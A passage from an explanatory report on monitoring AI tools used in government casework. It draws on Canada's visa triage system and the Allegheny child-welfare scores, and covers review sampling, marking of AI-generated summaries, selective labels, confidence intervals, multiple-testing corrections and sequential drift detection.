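*Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (Nalbandian, 2021) describes the original scheme, based partly on interviews with public servants. Rules written by experienced officers first pick out applications that need a person's attention, such as those with a possible criminal record or a missing consent letter for a child. A second set of rules, which a machine-learning system derived from past applications, sorts the rest into three tiers. In Tier 1, the simplest cases, the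 software does more than advise, because it finds the applicant eligible itself. Officers assess eligibility in Tiers 2 and 3. In every tier, an officer checks admissibility (matters such as security and crime) and makes the final decision.

During the pilot, IRCC sent 10% of each day's Tier 1 applications to officers for a full assessment without telling them that the software had already approved eligibility. It then compared the two results and aimed for 99% agreement, which the system achieved from its launch until February 2020. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), a later briefing for Parliament, confirmed that the department still sent some approved applications for full human review but gave the share only as "a certain percentage". By February 2026 the department had three models, for China, India and all other countries.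 According to IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), all three work the same way, and none can refuse an application or recommend refusal.

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines this system's published impact assessment and a peer review by Canada's National Research Council. IRCC rated the system at level 2 of 4, a moderate impact, and said that officers see neither the triage rules nor the system's analysis of an application, which helps keep their judgement independent. The peer reviewers found that the model was a decision tree, a series of simple tests that a person can follow, and they endorsed retraining it every three months. Frequent retraining is a good reason to sample every day, since an agreement rate from last year may describe rules that no longer exist. Das and colleagues also found little detail on which features the model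 uses or how IRCC defines the tiers, so outsiders can't judge whether the types are well chosen.

IRCC built similar tools for work permits, using only rules written by staff. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) describes a continuing check on whether officers reach the same positive findings as those tools. However, officers who process these applications receive a spreadsheet that shows the triage result. If the officers doing the check can also see that result, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be in a blind check.

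Even 99% agreement in a blind check is weaker evidence than it seems, because officers would approve almost all Tier 1 applications anyway. When IRCC tested the youth work-permit tool on past seasons, officers had approved all 37,197 applications that the tool placed in Tier 1 for 2019, and all but five of the 34,232 for 2022.

The agreement rate is an average too, so it can hide low agreement within a particular group. The daily sample covers only Tier 1, so it cannot show how many simple applications the software wrongly sends to the slower tiers. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reported in 2026 that no independent review had examined whether the triage system produces uneven outcomes.

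### Dividing 1,000 reviews among five types

The claims office can review only 1,000 files a year, or 2% of its claims, and has to decide how to divide those reviews among claim types. Proportional sampling gives each type the same share of reviews as it has of claims. Equal allocation gives each of the five types 200 reviews.

| Type | Share of claims | Reviews, proportional | Reviews, equal | Failures in the equal sample |
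|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 600 | 200 | 10 |
| B | 24% | 240 | 200 | 10 |
| C | 10% | 100 | 200 | 10 |
| D | 4.8% | 48 | 200 | 10 |
| E | 1.2% | 12 | 200 | 24 |

Proportional sampling is the obvious choice for estimating the overall failure rate, but it gives type E only 12 reviews. The office would expect to find one or two failures among them, and about 22% of the time it would find none. With 200 reviews it would expect 24 failures, compared with ten in a type that fails 5% of the time. (Real samples would vary around these numbers, and judging whether a difference is more than luck needs the statistical tests that come later.)

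Equal allocation creates a new problem when the office calculates its overall rate. Reviewers found 64 failures in 1,000 files, but the overall failure rate is not 6.4%, because type E supplied a fifth of the reviews and only 1.2% of the claims. The office has to multiply each type's failure rate by that type's share of the caseload and add up the results:

(0.60 × 5%) + (0.24 × 5%) + (0.10 × 5%) + (0.048 × 5%) + (0.012 × 12%) = 5.08%.

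This corrects the bias, but the overall rate's typical sampling error is about 1.0 percentage points, compared with 0.7 under proportional sampling. The error rises mainly because type A has 60% of the claims but gets 200 reviews instead of 600. An office that needs both the overall rate and a rate for each type could give every type 100 reviews and divide the other 500 in proportion to each type's share of claims. Type A would then get 400 reviews in total and type E 106.

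Within each type, software should draw files at random from all claims where the tool produced a summary. A supervisor asked to choose "typical" files will probably avoid long or messy ones, where the tool may do worst. Files that staff pull because of a complaint are worth reading but should be counted separately, since including them would inflate the failure rate.

Timing also matters for a small type. Type E claims arrive at about 50 a month, so spreading 200 reviews over the year means about 17 a month. If the office reviewed every type E claim instead, it would finish all 200 in four months. It could act sooner, but it would have no type E reviews left to detect drift later in the year.

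### Marking a generated summary

Quality review of a random sample is the best evidence an agency can get on summaries, because the agency chooses the files and doesn't have to wait for somebody to object. How good that evidence is depends on how reviewers work. In the Canadian check, officers could assess an application without knowing what the software had found. A person reviewing a summary has to see it at some point, but should first read the full file and list the facts that bear on the decision. A reviewer who starts with the summary will tend to check what it contains and may never notice what it leaves out.

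Suppose a claimant said through an interpreter that she stopped work in March, went back for two weeks in May and then stopped again. The summary includes only that she stopped work in March. That statement is true, so a reviewer who checked each sentence against the file would pass it. But if the rules require a continuous absence from work, those two weeks could decide the claim.

Reviewers therefore have to compare in both directions. They check whether the summary includes, distorts or omits each fact on their list, then whether the file supports, contradicts or doesn't address each statement in the summary. They judge whether each error could have changed the decision or the questions the official went on to ask, and the summary fails if any could have. Recording omissions and false statements in separate columns helps later, because they may need different restrictions.

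Reviewers will disagree about which errors matter, so the office should have two people mark some of the same files independently. Simple percentage agreement is misleading when failures are rare. Suppose two reviewers each mark 100 summaries. Both fail the same six and pass the same 86, and each fails four that the other passes. They agree on 92%, but two people who each failed a random 10% would agree on 82% by luck. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond luck by the most that was possible:

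(0.92 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.56.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.56 is mediocre. Both reviewers failed only six of the 14 summaries that at least one of them failed. They need to discuss the other eight, write clearer instructions and have a third person settle any they still disagree on. The office should also divide the files of each type among its reviewers. If the strictest reviewer marked all the type E files, type E would look worse than the other types even if its summaries were just as good.

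Reading 1,000 full files takes a lot of time, and it is tempting to have another AI model mark all 50,000 summaries. Rao and colleagues include the balance between automated and human checking among the unsettled questions in monitoring. One workshop participant asked how human marking should interact with a model acting as judge. At a minimum, the office should run the AI marker on files that people have already marked, and compare the results for each case type. These invented results show why:

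| | Type A | Type E |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries marked by people | 200 | 200 |
| Failures that people found | 10 | 24 |
| Of those, failures the AI marker also found | 8 | 9 |
| Good summaries the AI marker wrongly failed | 4 | 3 |
| Failure rate according to people | 5% | 12% |
| Failure rate according to the AI marker | 6% | 6% |

If an AI marker is fairly accurate for type A but misses most of the failures in type E, its results will hide the difference between the types. This could easily happen if the marker relies on the same faulty transcript as the tool that wrote the summary. The office could correct the marker's rates for its known errors, but each type would need its own correction, which would require the human reviews the office hoped to avoid. An AI marker is more useful for choosing extra files for people to read, as long as the random sample continues.

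### Appeals, complaints and staff reports

Other evidence comes in without sampling. It costs less and can be quicker, but the people who supply it are not typical of all claimants.

Appeals are useful evidence because an independent person has reviewed the case. But people appeal when they lose, so an appeal record contains almost nothing about claims that the office wrongly approved. People with lawyers, money and a good command of the language are also more likely to appeal. Suppose bad summaries cause 30 wrong refusals a year in type E and one in ten of those people appeals. The office would see three appeals, perhaps a year later, and each could succeed for a reason unrelated to the summary. Appeal officers should record the case type and whether the original official had an AI summary. A cluster of reversals in one type is a good reason to review more files of that type, but a lack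 of reversals is poor evidence that the tool works.

Complaints have the same bias, and a complainant may not know that the agency used AI at all. Yameena Ansari, an immigration lawyer in Canada, told New Canadian Media that applicants seldom learn how their file moved through the system. The records they can obtain contain no simple note of whether automated triage was used, and applicants have no formal way to challenge the triage result. Das and colleagues studied more than 3,200 posts in Reddit forums on immigration to Canada and found that people with visitor visa problems rarely discussed the software. They wrote about refusals and delays, and compared bank balances and travel histories to guess what officers wanted. An agency that searched its complaints for the word "algorithm" would miss nearly all of these people.

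Sometimes a complaint reveals an error that only the applicant could recognise. The Toronto Star reported in March 2026 that IRCC had refused a permanent residence application after a review that used generative AI included invented details about the applicant's job duties. IRCC says it does not allow officers to use generative AI when deciding applications. A case like this can prompt the agency to find out how many other files it handled the same way, though one case is not enough to estimate a failure rate.

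Staff often notice a pattern of errors before it shows up in the statistics. An official who handles most of the interpreted interviews may see within weeks that summaries mix up the interpreter and the claimant. Staff reports can also explain why a fault happens and suggest new case types. They are less reliable for measuring how often a fault occurs, because busy teams may report nothing and teams that dislike the tool may report trivial errors. Staff also report only the errors they see, which are more likely to be false statements than omissions. A reporting button that attaches the case number will save work later, because the agency can then look up the case type itself.

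### Overrides and the Allegheny scores

The override rate is easy to collect, since officials record overrides in the ordinary course of work, but it is an ambiguous measure of the tool's quality. A high rate may mean that the tool is poor or that staff distrust it, and a low rate may mean that the tool is good or that staff have stopped checking.

An accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers measure how staff respond to wrong outputs in real cases. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a tool that the county introduced in August 2016 for its child-welfare hotline. Call workers decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect should be investigated, or "screened in". The tool scored each report from 1 to 20, based on the chance that a child would later enter care or be the subject of another report. If the predicted risk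 of entering care was high enough, the tool showed a "mandatory" label, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

A technical fault sometimes made the system read zeros where a family's records contained real entries, so workers saw some incorrect scores. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the launch.

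Workers paid attention to the tool but did not follow it blindly. Among reports that deserved the mandatory label according to the recalculated scores, the share they screened in rose from 58% before the launch to 71% after it. They screened in 66% of all reports shown with the label, and 57% of those shown with it by mistake. They were better at catching scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of the reports whose true score was higher, and about 30% of the others.

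In this study, "wrong" means different from what the model should have calculated, not necessarily wrong about the child. Some reports with a mistaken label may well have deserved an investigation because of what the caller said. The study is still good evidence that experienced staff can notice errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that these workers could hear the call and look up the original records, and had learned the job before the tool existed. The researchers were unsure whether newer staff would do as well.

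The results are less encouraging for an agency that wants to use overrides to detect failures. Workers overrode about 43% of the mistaken labels, but they also overrode many correct ones. Suppose officials override 43% of wrong outputs and 30% of right ones. If the failure rate rose from 5% to 12%, the override rate would rise only from 30.7% to 31.6%. That change would probably go unnoticed in a monthly report, and in a type with 600 cases a year it would be indistinguishable from chance. Large, sudden changes in overrides are worth investigating, but a steady rate is weak evidence that the failure rate hasn't risen.

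Working conditions can make overrides even less informative. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* explains that officers can overturn the software's finding that an applicant is eligible. But Nalbandian found that officers had instructions not to revisit that finding unless relevant information came up during their other checks, so overrides would probably be rare however good the software was. In 2026 the immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed pointed to internal IRCC figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary resident application. If that is right, they have much less chance to catch an error than someone who listens to a call and searches the records.

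A summary contains no recommendation for officials to override, so the claims office could instead log how often they open the full interview before deciding. An official can open an interview without reading it, but if hardly anyone opens the interviews in type E cases, staff are unlikely to catch the omissions.

### Outcomes and selective labels

Outcome data record what happened after the tool ran, such as how many claims officials refused or how many flagged cases turned out to be fraud. Agencies usually have plenty of these data but can easily compare the wrong groups. A committee of Canada's House of Commons examined Chinook, a spreadsheet that displays visa applications in a condensed form and does not use AI. In 2021 officers refused 42% of the visitor visa applications they processed with Chinook, compared with an average of 26%. The committee warned that the spreadsheet might not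 be the cause of the gap. Officers used Chinook only for applications from abroad, while the average also included applications from people already in Canada. Comparing refusals within one case type would remove at least that difference.

A harder problem, known as selective labels, arises when the tool affects which outcomes the agency sees. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims, half on paper and half online, and a tool flags 500 of them for possible fraud. Investigators look only at the flagged claims. They confirm fraud in 80 of the 400 flagged paper claims and 20 of the 100 flagged online claims. The flags are right 20% of the time for both types, so the tool appears to treat them equally. The records also contain four times as many confirmed frauds among paper claims as among online claims.

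Both impressions could be wrong, because nobody has looked at the other 9,500 claims. The agency finds more fraud in paper claims partly because it checks them four times as often. If it retrains the tool on these records, the tool will probably flag even more paper claims, and the next year's records will seem to show that the tool was right.

The remedy is to investigate some unflagged claims chosen at random. Suppose the agency checks 250 of each type:

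| | Paper | Online |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Flagged and investigated | 400 | 100 |
| Fraud confirmed among flagged claims | 80 | 20 |
| Unflagged claims | 4,600 | 4,900 |
| Unflagged claims checked at random | 250 | 250 |
| Fraud found in the random checks | 7 | 9 |
| Estimated fraud among all unflagged claims | 129 | 176 |
| Estimated total fraud | 209 | 196 |
| Share of the fraud that the tool flagged | 38% | 10% |

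The agency estimates the number of fraudulent claims among all unflagged paper claims by multiplying 4,600 by 7 ÷ 250, which gives 129. It does the same for online claims. Fraud now appears about equally common in the two types, and the tool misses about nine-tenths of the fraud in online claims. The estimates are based on only 16 cases of fraud and could be well off, but the agency could not have made them without the random checks.

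With these checks, the agency has doubled its investigations to find 16 more cases and has looked into the affairs of hundreds of people whom nobody suspected. It can reduce both the work and the intrusion by starting with a short check of the documents and going further only if something looks wrong. Where possible, investigators shouldn't know which files the tool flagged, because they may dig harder into those files and make the flags seem more accurate than they are.

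Canada has at least one tool with a check of this kind. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps manage benefit claims describes random manual checks of claims where officials expect no change in benefits. IRCC has a fraud tool with the same problem as the invented one. It looks for patterns in cases where officers have confirmed misuse, for example by finding a false document, and IRCC uses those patterns to select new applications for verification. IRCC does not pass the tool's output directly to the officers who decide those applications, which protects against automation bias but not against selective labels. If officers have checked documents from some countries more often, they will have confirmed more fraud there.

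Random checks cannot recover every missing outcome. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not see whether the county would have opened a case for a family when workers had screened out the report. The county could, in principle, investigate a small random sample of those reports. A visa office can track how visitors behave after it admits them, as IRCC does, but it can't observe whether the people it refused would have left on time. It is unlikely to admit some of them at random to find out. The best it can do for those cases is have a second officer assess the full application without seeing the first decision.

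## Deciding whether a case type has a problem

After a year of reviews, the claims office has a count of failures for each case type. Suppose reviewers failed 24 of the 200 summaries they read in type E, the claims with an interview through an interpreter, and 10 of 200 in each of the other four types. Some of that gap could be luck. To judge how much, the office needs both the failure rate it expects from a tool that works normally, here 5%, and the rate it considers intolerable, here 10%. It needs to have chosen both before anyone opened a file, because otherwise it could always set the intolerable rate just above the worst result. The office has to set that rate by judgment, since it depends on how much harm a bad summary does and how easily someone can undo it.

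Rao and colleagues report that practitioners have repeatedly called for guidance on monitoring methods. Most of the statistical methods needed for a caseload like this one are decades old and can be run in a spreadsheet.

### What a small sample can show

Proportional sampling would have given type E only 12 reviews. At a true failure rate of 12%, there is about a 22% chance that all 12 summaries pass (0.88, the chance that one summary passes, raised to the power of 12). At the expected 5% rate, that chance is 54%, so 12 passes are only weak evidence that a type's failure rate is 5% rather than 12%.

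A confidence interval puts a range around the observed rate. A method for 95% intervals produces a range that contains the true rate in about 95 of every 100 samples. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page of the institute's statistics handbook, gives the Wilson interval, which works for almost any sample size. It moves the observed rate slightly towards 50% and then adds a margin on each side, which shrinks as the number of reviews grows:

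(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed failure rate, n is the number of reviews, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Failures | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 in 12 | 0% | 0% to 24% |
| 1 in 12 | 8.3% | 1.5% to 35% |
| 10 in 200 | 5% | 2.7% to 9.0% |
| 24 in 200 | 12% | 8.2% to 17.2% |

For one failure in 12, the more familiar formula, which adds and subtracts a margin without the adjustment, gives a range of −7% to 24%, but a failure rate can't be negative.

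With 200 reviews, the interval for type E is above 5%, so its summaries almost certainly fail more often than the office expects. The interval still includes 10%, so the office has not shown that the rate is intolerable. If the true rate were 10%, a sample of 200 would contain 24 or more failures about a fifth of the time.

It is more practical to test whether a type's rate is worse than the expected 5% than to wait for proof that it exceeds the intolerable rate of 10%. If the true rate is 12%, that proof would take about 1,470 reviews, and type E produces only 600 claims a year. The intolerable rate is still useful for deciding how many reviews the test against 5% needs.

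Small groups cause the same problem in medicine. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) used more than 250,000 critical-care admissions to look for patients about whom two models disagreed. The result was statistically distinguishable for the broad group with cardiac diagnoses. A narrower group, defined by age as well, had a high estimate but too few patients for a firm conclusion, even in a dataset that large.

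The 200 reviewed files are a third of the year's type E claims, which reduces the uncertainty about that year. PEAS's *Finite Populations Corrections*, from an online guide to survey analysis, multiplies the standard error (the typical sampling error) by the square root of the share of cases left unsampled. Here that factor is √(2/3), or 0.82. *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples*, from Statistics Canada, uses an "effective sample size" in place of n. For type E it would be 300, and the interval would narrow to about 9% to 16%.

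The correction is only valid for statements about the cases the office sampled from. The office should use the narrower interval to estimate how many of this year's 600 claimants had a bad summary, and the wider one to decide whether to keep using the tool next year. For the same reason, NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 announcement of statistical guidance for AI evaluation, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of test questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions.

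### How many reviews are enough

A test can raise a false alarm about a type that fails at the normal 5% rate, or it can miss a type that fails at 10%. The office decides how often it will accept each mistake. A common choice is a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real problem (80% power). The test is one-sided because the office is only looking for types that fail more often than expected.

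The required number of reviews depends on how far results vary by chance at each of the two rates, compared with the gap between the rates. NIST's *Sample sizes required* adds the two amounts of variation, each multiplied by a factor for the accepted risk, then divides by the gap and squares the result:

((1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.10 × 0.90)) ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 150.

An optional correction, which accounts for failures coming in whole numbers, adds 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20 reviews. Because the formula squares the gap the office wants to detect, halving that gap would roughly quadruple the number of reviews needed.

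These 150 reviews are all of one case type. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) shows that if an auditor instead samples the whole caseload at random, the total needed is the number of reviews required for a small group divided by that group's share of cases. For type E, that is 150 ÷ 0.012, or 12,500 reviews, but the office can do only 1,000. The paper also shows that an overall audit can pass while a subgroup is above the limit, as it would here at 5.08%.

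### False alarms from testing many types

The office is testing five types, and each test adds to the chance of a false alarm. If all five types really had a 5% failure rate, and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, put the figure at 34% for eight independent tests and 64% for 20. An office that splits its caseload by language, region and form might easily run 40 tests, and would expect two false alarms even if nothing were wrong.

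The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted risk by the number of tests. With five types, the accepted risk per test falls from 5% to 1%, and the required sample rises from 150 to about 231 reviews per type. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) combines this correction with Wilson intervals to compare each group of patients with everyone else.

With 200 reviews per type, the claims office needs at least 19 failures to conclude at the 1% level that a type is worse than expected. A type with a true failure rate of 10% would reach 19 only about 63% of the time, which is short of 80% power. A type with a true rate of 12% would reach it about 89% of the time. Type E's 24 failures are well above this stricter threshold. If its true rate were 5%, the chance of 24 or more failures would be below one in 10,000.

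When there are dozens of types, Bonferroni requires a real problem to meet a very strict standard before it is flagged. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of alarms that are false. It uses each type's p-value, the chance of a result at least that bad if the type were normal. With five types, the office sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with one-fifth of 5%, the next with two-fifths of 5%, and so on. It then flags every type up to and including the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies this procedure to groups that an AI system may treat unfairly.

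Gelman and colleagues show that the choice of correction can change the results. In their example, a programme for premature babies at eight sites, the effect was significant at seven sites without correction, six when the share of false alarms was controlled, and five with Bonferroni. Bonferroni is simple and loses little statistical power when there are only five case types. With 40, it makes more sense to flag types using a lenient threshold and then draw a fresh sample from each flagged type, since few false alarms will recur.

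### Partial pooling

Gelman and colleagues object to making each test stricter. They prefer a model that estimates all the groups (here, case types) together and pulls each group's result towards the average, most strongly where there is little data. This method, called partial pooling, lies between treating all case types as identical and estimating each one from its own data alone.

A simple version adds imaginary reviews with the average failure rate to every type. If true rates usually differ from the 5% average by about two percentage points, then 100 imaginary reviews with five failures are about right:

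(failures + 5) ÷ (reviews + 100).

Suppose the office reviewed ten files in one language and found three failures. The raw failure rate is 30%, but the pooled estimate is 8 ÷ 110, or 7.3%, which is a more sensible basis for planning. For a case type with ten failures in 200 files, the pooled estimate stays at the raw rate of 5%.

Borrowing information from related groups helps most when groups are tiny. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses hospital data on 5,000 patients with diabetes. Of the 2,689 women, 620 were over 80, and only six of those were Hispanic. Nearly half of the 32 groups had fewer than 25 patients. Borrowing information gave considerably more accurate estimates than calculating each group's rate separately, especially for the small groups.

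But pooling can hide a real difference in one case type. It turns type E's 24 failures in 200 into 29 in 300, which lowers the estimate from 12% to 9.7%, just under the office's intolerable rate. If type E's true rate is close to the 12% that reviewers found, the pooled estimate is too low because the model pulls it towards the rate for claims that involve no interpreter.

Researchers who compare health care providers have argued for years about whether to use pooled models or separate estimates. *Statistical profiling of hospital performance using acute coronary syndrome mortality* found that pooled models were less likely to classify hospitals as better or worse than expected. Nguyen, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *High-Dimensional Fixed Effects Profiling Models and Applications in End-Stage Kidney Disease Patients*, review simulations in which pooled models had a smaller average error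 across all providers but were worse at identifying the truly bad ones. Those simulations mostly involved events affecting 14% to 40% of patients. Separate estimates become less stable when events are rarer, but mainly for the best providers, which matters less to an agency looking for the worst performers.

A claims office could reasonably use pooled estimates to compare languages within type E, where it has few files in each language, and keep a separate estimate for type E as a whole. It should avoid estimating the amount of pooling from its own five types, because five rates provide very little information about how much types differ in general.

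### Checking results as they arrive

All these calculations assume that the office sets the number of reviews in advance and checks the results once, at the end. In practice, a manager sees new results every month and wants to act as soon as something looks wrong. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that an ordinary confidence interval holds only for a sample size fixed in advance.

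A measured failure rate fluctuates as reviews come in, so a manager who checks it often will eventually find it unusually high by chance. If the office repeats a standard two-sided 5% test after each of ten equal batches, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. According to Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, someone who checks daily for a year will almost certainly see one. With no limit on the number of checks, the chance rises to 100%.

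A running likelihood ratio avoids this. It compares how well failure rates of 10% and 5% predict the results so far. The ratio starts at 1. A failure is twice as likely at 10% as at 5%, so each failure multiplies the ratio by 2. A pass is slightly less likely at 10%, so each pass multiplies it by 0.90 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.947. The office decides in advance to act if the ratio ever reaches 20.

| Reviews | Failures in type E | Ratio | Failures in a normal type | Ratio |
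|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3 | 2.4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 6 | 5.9 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 75 | 9 | 14.4 | 4 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 12 | 35.2 | 5 | 0.2 |

If the true failure rate is 5% or lower, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the office checks and however long it keeps monitoring. This follows from Ville's inequality (1939). The ratio behaves like the money held by a gambler who starts with £1 in a fair game. The game is fair because, at a 5% failure rate, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947, which is 1. If more than one gambler in 20 reached £20, the average holding would exceed £1, which is impossible in a fair game.

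To estimate how long detection takes, the office can divide the logarithm of 20 by the average amount that each review adds to the logarithm of the ratio. At a true rate of 12%, that average is

0.12 × ln 2 + 0.88 × ln 0.9474 = 0.0356,

and 3.00 ÷ 0.0356 is about 84 reviews. At a true rate of 10%, it takes about 145. With 17 type E reviews a month, 84 reviews take five months. If the office reviewed all 50 claims that arrive each month, it would take less than two.

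The 84 is an average, so some runs will take much longer. Detection is also slow when the true rate lies between the two rates the ratio compares. At 8% it would take more than 500 reviews, and below about 7% the ratio tends to shrink, so the office may never get an alarm. An office that wants to catch an 8% rate should use a ratio that compares 8% with 5%. If the office runs a ratio for each of the five types and wants an overall 5% limit on false alarms, it should act when a ratio reaches 100 instead of 20. Detection would then take about 129 reviews at a true rate of 12%, and 223 at 10%.

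*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) extends this method to auditors who choose which cases to examine next based on what they have already found. The extended method keeps the limit on false alarms and sometimes reached a conclusion after as few as 20 observations. A reviewer who suspected a problem with a certain kind of interview could therefore choose more of those interviews to check without invalidating the test. But the files would no longer be a random sample, so the office couldn't use them to estimate the failure rate of the whole case type.

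### Detecting a tool that gets worse later

The running ratio suits a tool that is faulty from the start. If the tool works normally for a long time and then deteriorates, the ratio has to rise from a very low value. After 200 reviews with ten failures, for example, it would be about 0.035. If the failure rate then rose to 12%, the office would need roughly 178 more reviews for the ratio to reach 20, about twice as many as if the ratio had started fresh.

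A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, a standard method in factory quality control, solves this by never letting the ratio fall below 1. The AI tool cannot build up credit for past good work, so a later deterioration shows up about as quickly as a fault present at launch. However, the 5% limit on ever having a false alarm no longer applies, because a chart that keeps restarting will eventually raise one. With the multipliers and trigger above, a normal case type would cause a false alarm about once in 1,300 reviews. At 200 reviews a year per type, that is one every six or seven years for a single type, and one about every 16 months across all five.

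Most offices could accept that. They could run both methods on the same reviews, using the running ratio to check a new tool and the CUSUM chart to check for drift.

A recent method by Farran is designed to detect late changes while guaranteeing a limit on false alarms. It starts a new running test at every observation and combines the tests with weights that add up to 1, which keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 5%. It was compared on simulated data with seven existing drift detectors at their default settings. When nothing changed for 2,500 observations, the new method raised a false alarm in 3.8% of streams. Page–Hinkley, which is related to the CUSUM chart, did so in 99.6%, and three others did so in more than 90%. The best existing detector, ADWIN, raised fewer false alarms than the new method (0.9%) and caught a sudden change after 27 observations instead of 77, but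 it offers no guarantee for longer periods. These results mainly show the risk of relying on default settings. An office can still use a CUSUM chart if it tunes the chart to its own rates.

Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, starts a new analysis each month and signals a change when the plausible ranges from different starting months no longer overlap. The average time to a false alarm is at least 20 months. CUSUM charts provide the same kind of guarantee, which suits a tool that an agency expects to run for years.

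All these guarantees depend on assumptions about the data, and a monitor can raise far too many alarms when those assumptions fail. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) used a monitor of this kind to correct forecasting models on five real data streams, including electricity use and traffic. In theory, about seven of their 135 runs should have raised an alarm, but all 135 did. On artificial data that met the assumptions, the same software raised an alarm in at most one run out of 60. Two other detectors, one of them a CUSUM type, also raised alarms in all 135 real runs. Successive forecasts overlapped heavily, so one error tended to follow another.

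Randomly chosen claim files overlap much less, but they are not fully independent. One interpreter might conduct 30 of the interviews, or one strict reviewer might mark a whole week's files. That person alone could then cause a run of failures that pushes the ratio past 20. Han and Qu recommend testing the alarm, as installed, on data with no change in it. The claims office could run it on shuffled marks from a stable period, then on the same marks in their original order, and compare the results to see whether failures cluster.

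### Drift alarms that need no reviews

Reviews are slow, so many monitoring systems also track measures that a computer can calculate immediately and without reference answers. They compare this month's inputs or outputs with those from an earlier period, for instance the length of interviews, the share of scanned forms, the length of summaries or how often two models disagree.

One common measure, the population stability index, takes each category's change in share, multiplies it by the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old shares, and adds up the results. Suppose type E doubled from 1.2% to 2.4% of claims while type A fell from 60% to 58.8%:

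(0.012 × ln 2) + (−0.012 × ln 0.98) = 0.009.

A common rule of thumb treats anything below 0.1 as stable, so an office following it would not notice if the number of cases of the type with the worst summaries doubled. An office should therefore also track the count of each important type separately.

If the correct answer changes but the cases look the same, no alarm based on statistics calculated from the cases alone can detect the change, as *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains. In the paper's simulations of such changes, all the substitute measures stayed at exactly zero. For example, a court might rule that a two-week return to work interrupts an absence. The claims office's interviews and summaries would look the same as before, but a summary that omitted those two weeks would now fail review.

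*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, notes that the data can also change without affecting performance. For example, claims might get longer because of a new page of contact details that the tool handles well. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes a method, D3M, designed to ignore such harmless changes. However, D3M's statistical guarantees hold only under assumptions that an office without reference answers would have trouble checking.

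These drift alarms are most useful as a reason to review more files. If the average summary suddenly drops from 300 words to 220, for example, the office can review 50 files from each case type that week instead of waiting for the ordinary sample. A month without alarms doesn't justify reviewing fewer files than usual.

### Comparing the tool with unaided officials

The fair way to judge a 12% failure rate is to compare decisions made with the summary to decisions made without it. An official may catch an error in the summary before it does any harm, and officials who read a long interview without a summary also miss things. If they would do no better alone, taking the summary away slows their work without helping anyone.

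The office can randomly assign some type E claims to be decided from the full file only, then have reviewers check those decisions and the ones made with the summary for missed or mistaken facts. A comparison with results from before the tool was introduced is less reliable, because the claims, rules and staff may have changed. Letting officials choose when to use the summary is even less reliable, because they may skip it on the hardest files.

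Comparing two groups takes more decisions than testing one group against a fixed 5%, because both rates are uncertain. With the same 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, distinguishing a rate of 10% from one of 5% takes about 343 decisions in each group, or 686 in total, which is more than type E produces in a year. Distinguishing 12% from 5% takes about 196 in each group, which is feasible.

Suppose officials catch some of the summaries' failures, but 9% of type E decisions made with a summary still rest on a missed or mistaken fact. Withholding the summary from all 600 claims would add 200 staff hours a year.

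| Error rate without the summary | Errors avoided a year | Staff hours per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 30 | 6.7 |
| 8% | 6 | 33 |
| 11% | −12 | None avoided |

In the first row, most agencies would surely spend 6.7 hours to prevent a decision based on wrong facts. In the last row, officials do worse without the summary, so withholding it would add 12 errors. deVadoss proves in general that a measure that counts errors but ignores the cost of the human alternative will always favour withdrawal if people make fewer errors than the tool. Withdrawal is worth it only if the errors avoided matter more than the extra work.

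However, performing well relative to officials does not make a high failure rate acceptable. If the tool and officials both fail 12% of the time, the office's problem with interpreted interviews predates the tool, and the office now has the evidence to fix it.

### Tool, cases or reviewers

When a failure rate rises, the tool is the obvious suspect, but the cases may have become harder or the reviewers stricter. Suppose type E contains short interviews, where summaries fail 4% of the time, and long ones, where they fail 20% of the time. If long interviews go from a quarter of the type to half, the overall rate rises from 8% to 12% although the tool works exactly as before:

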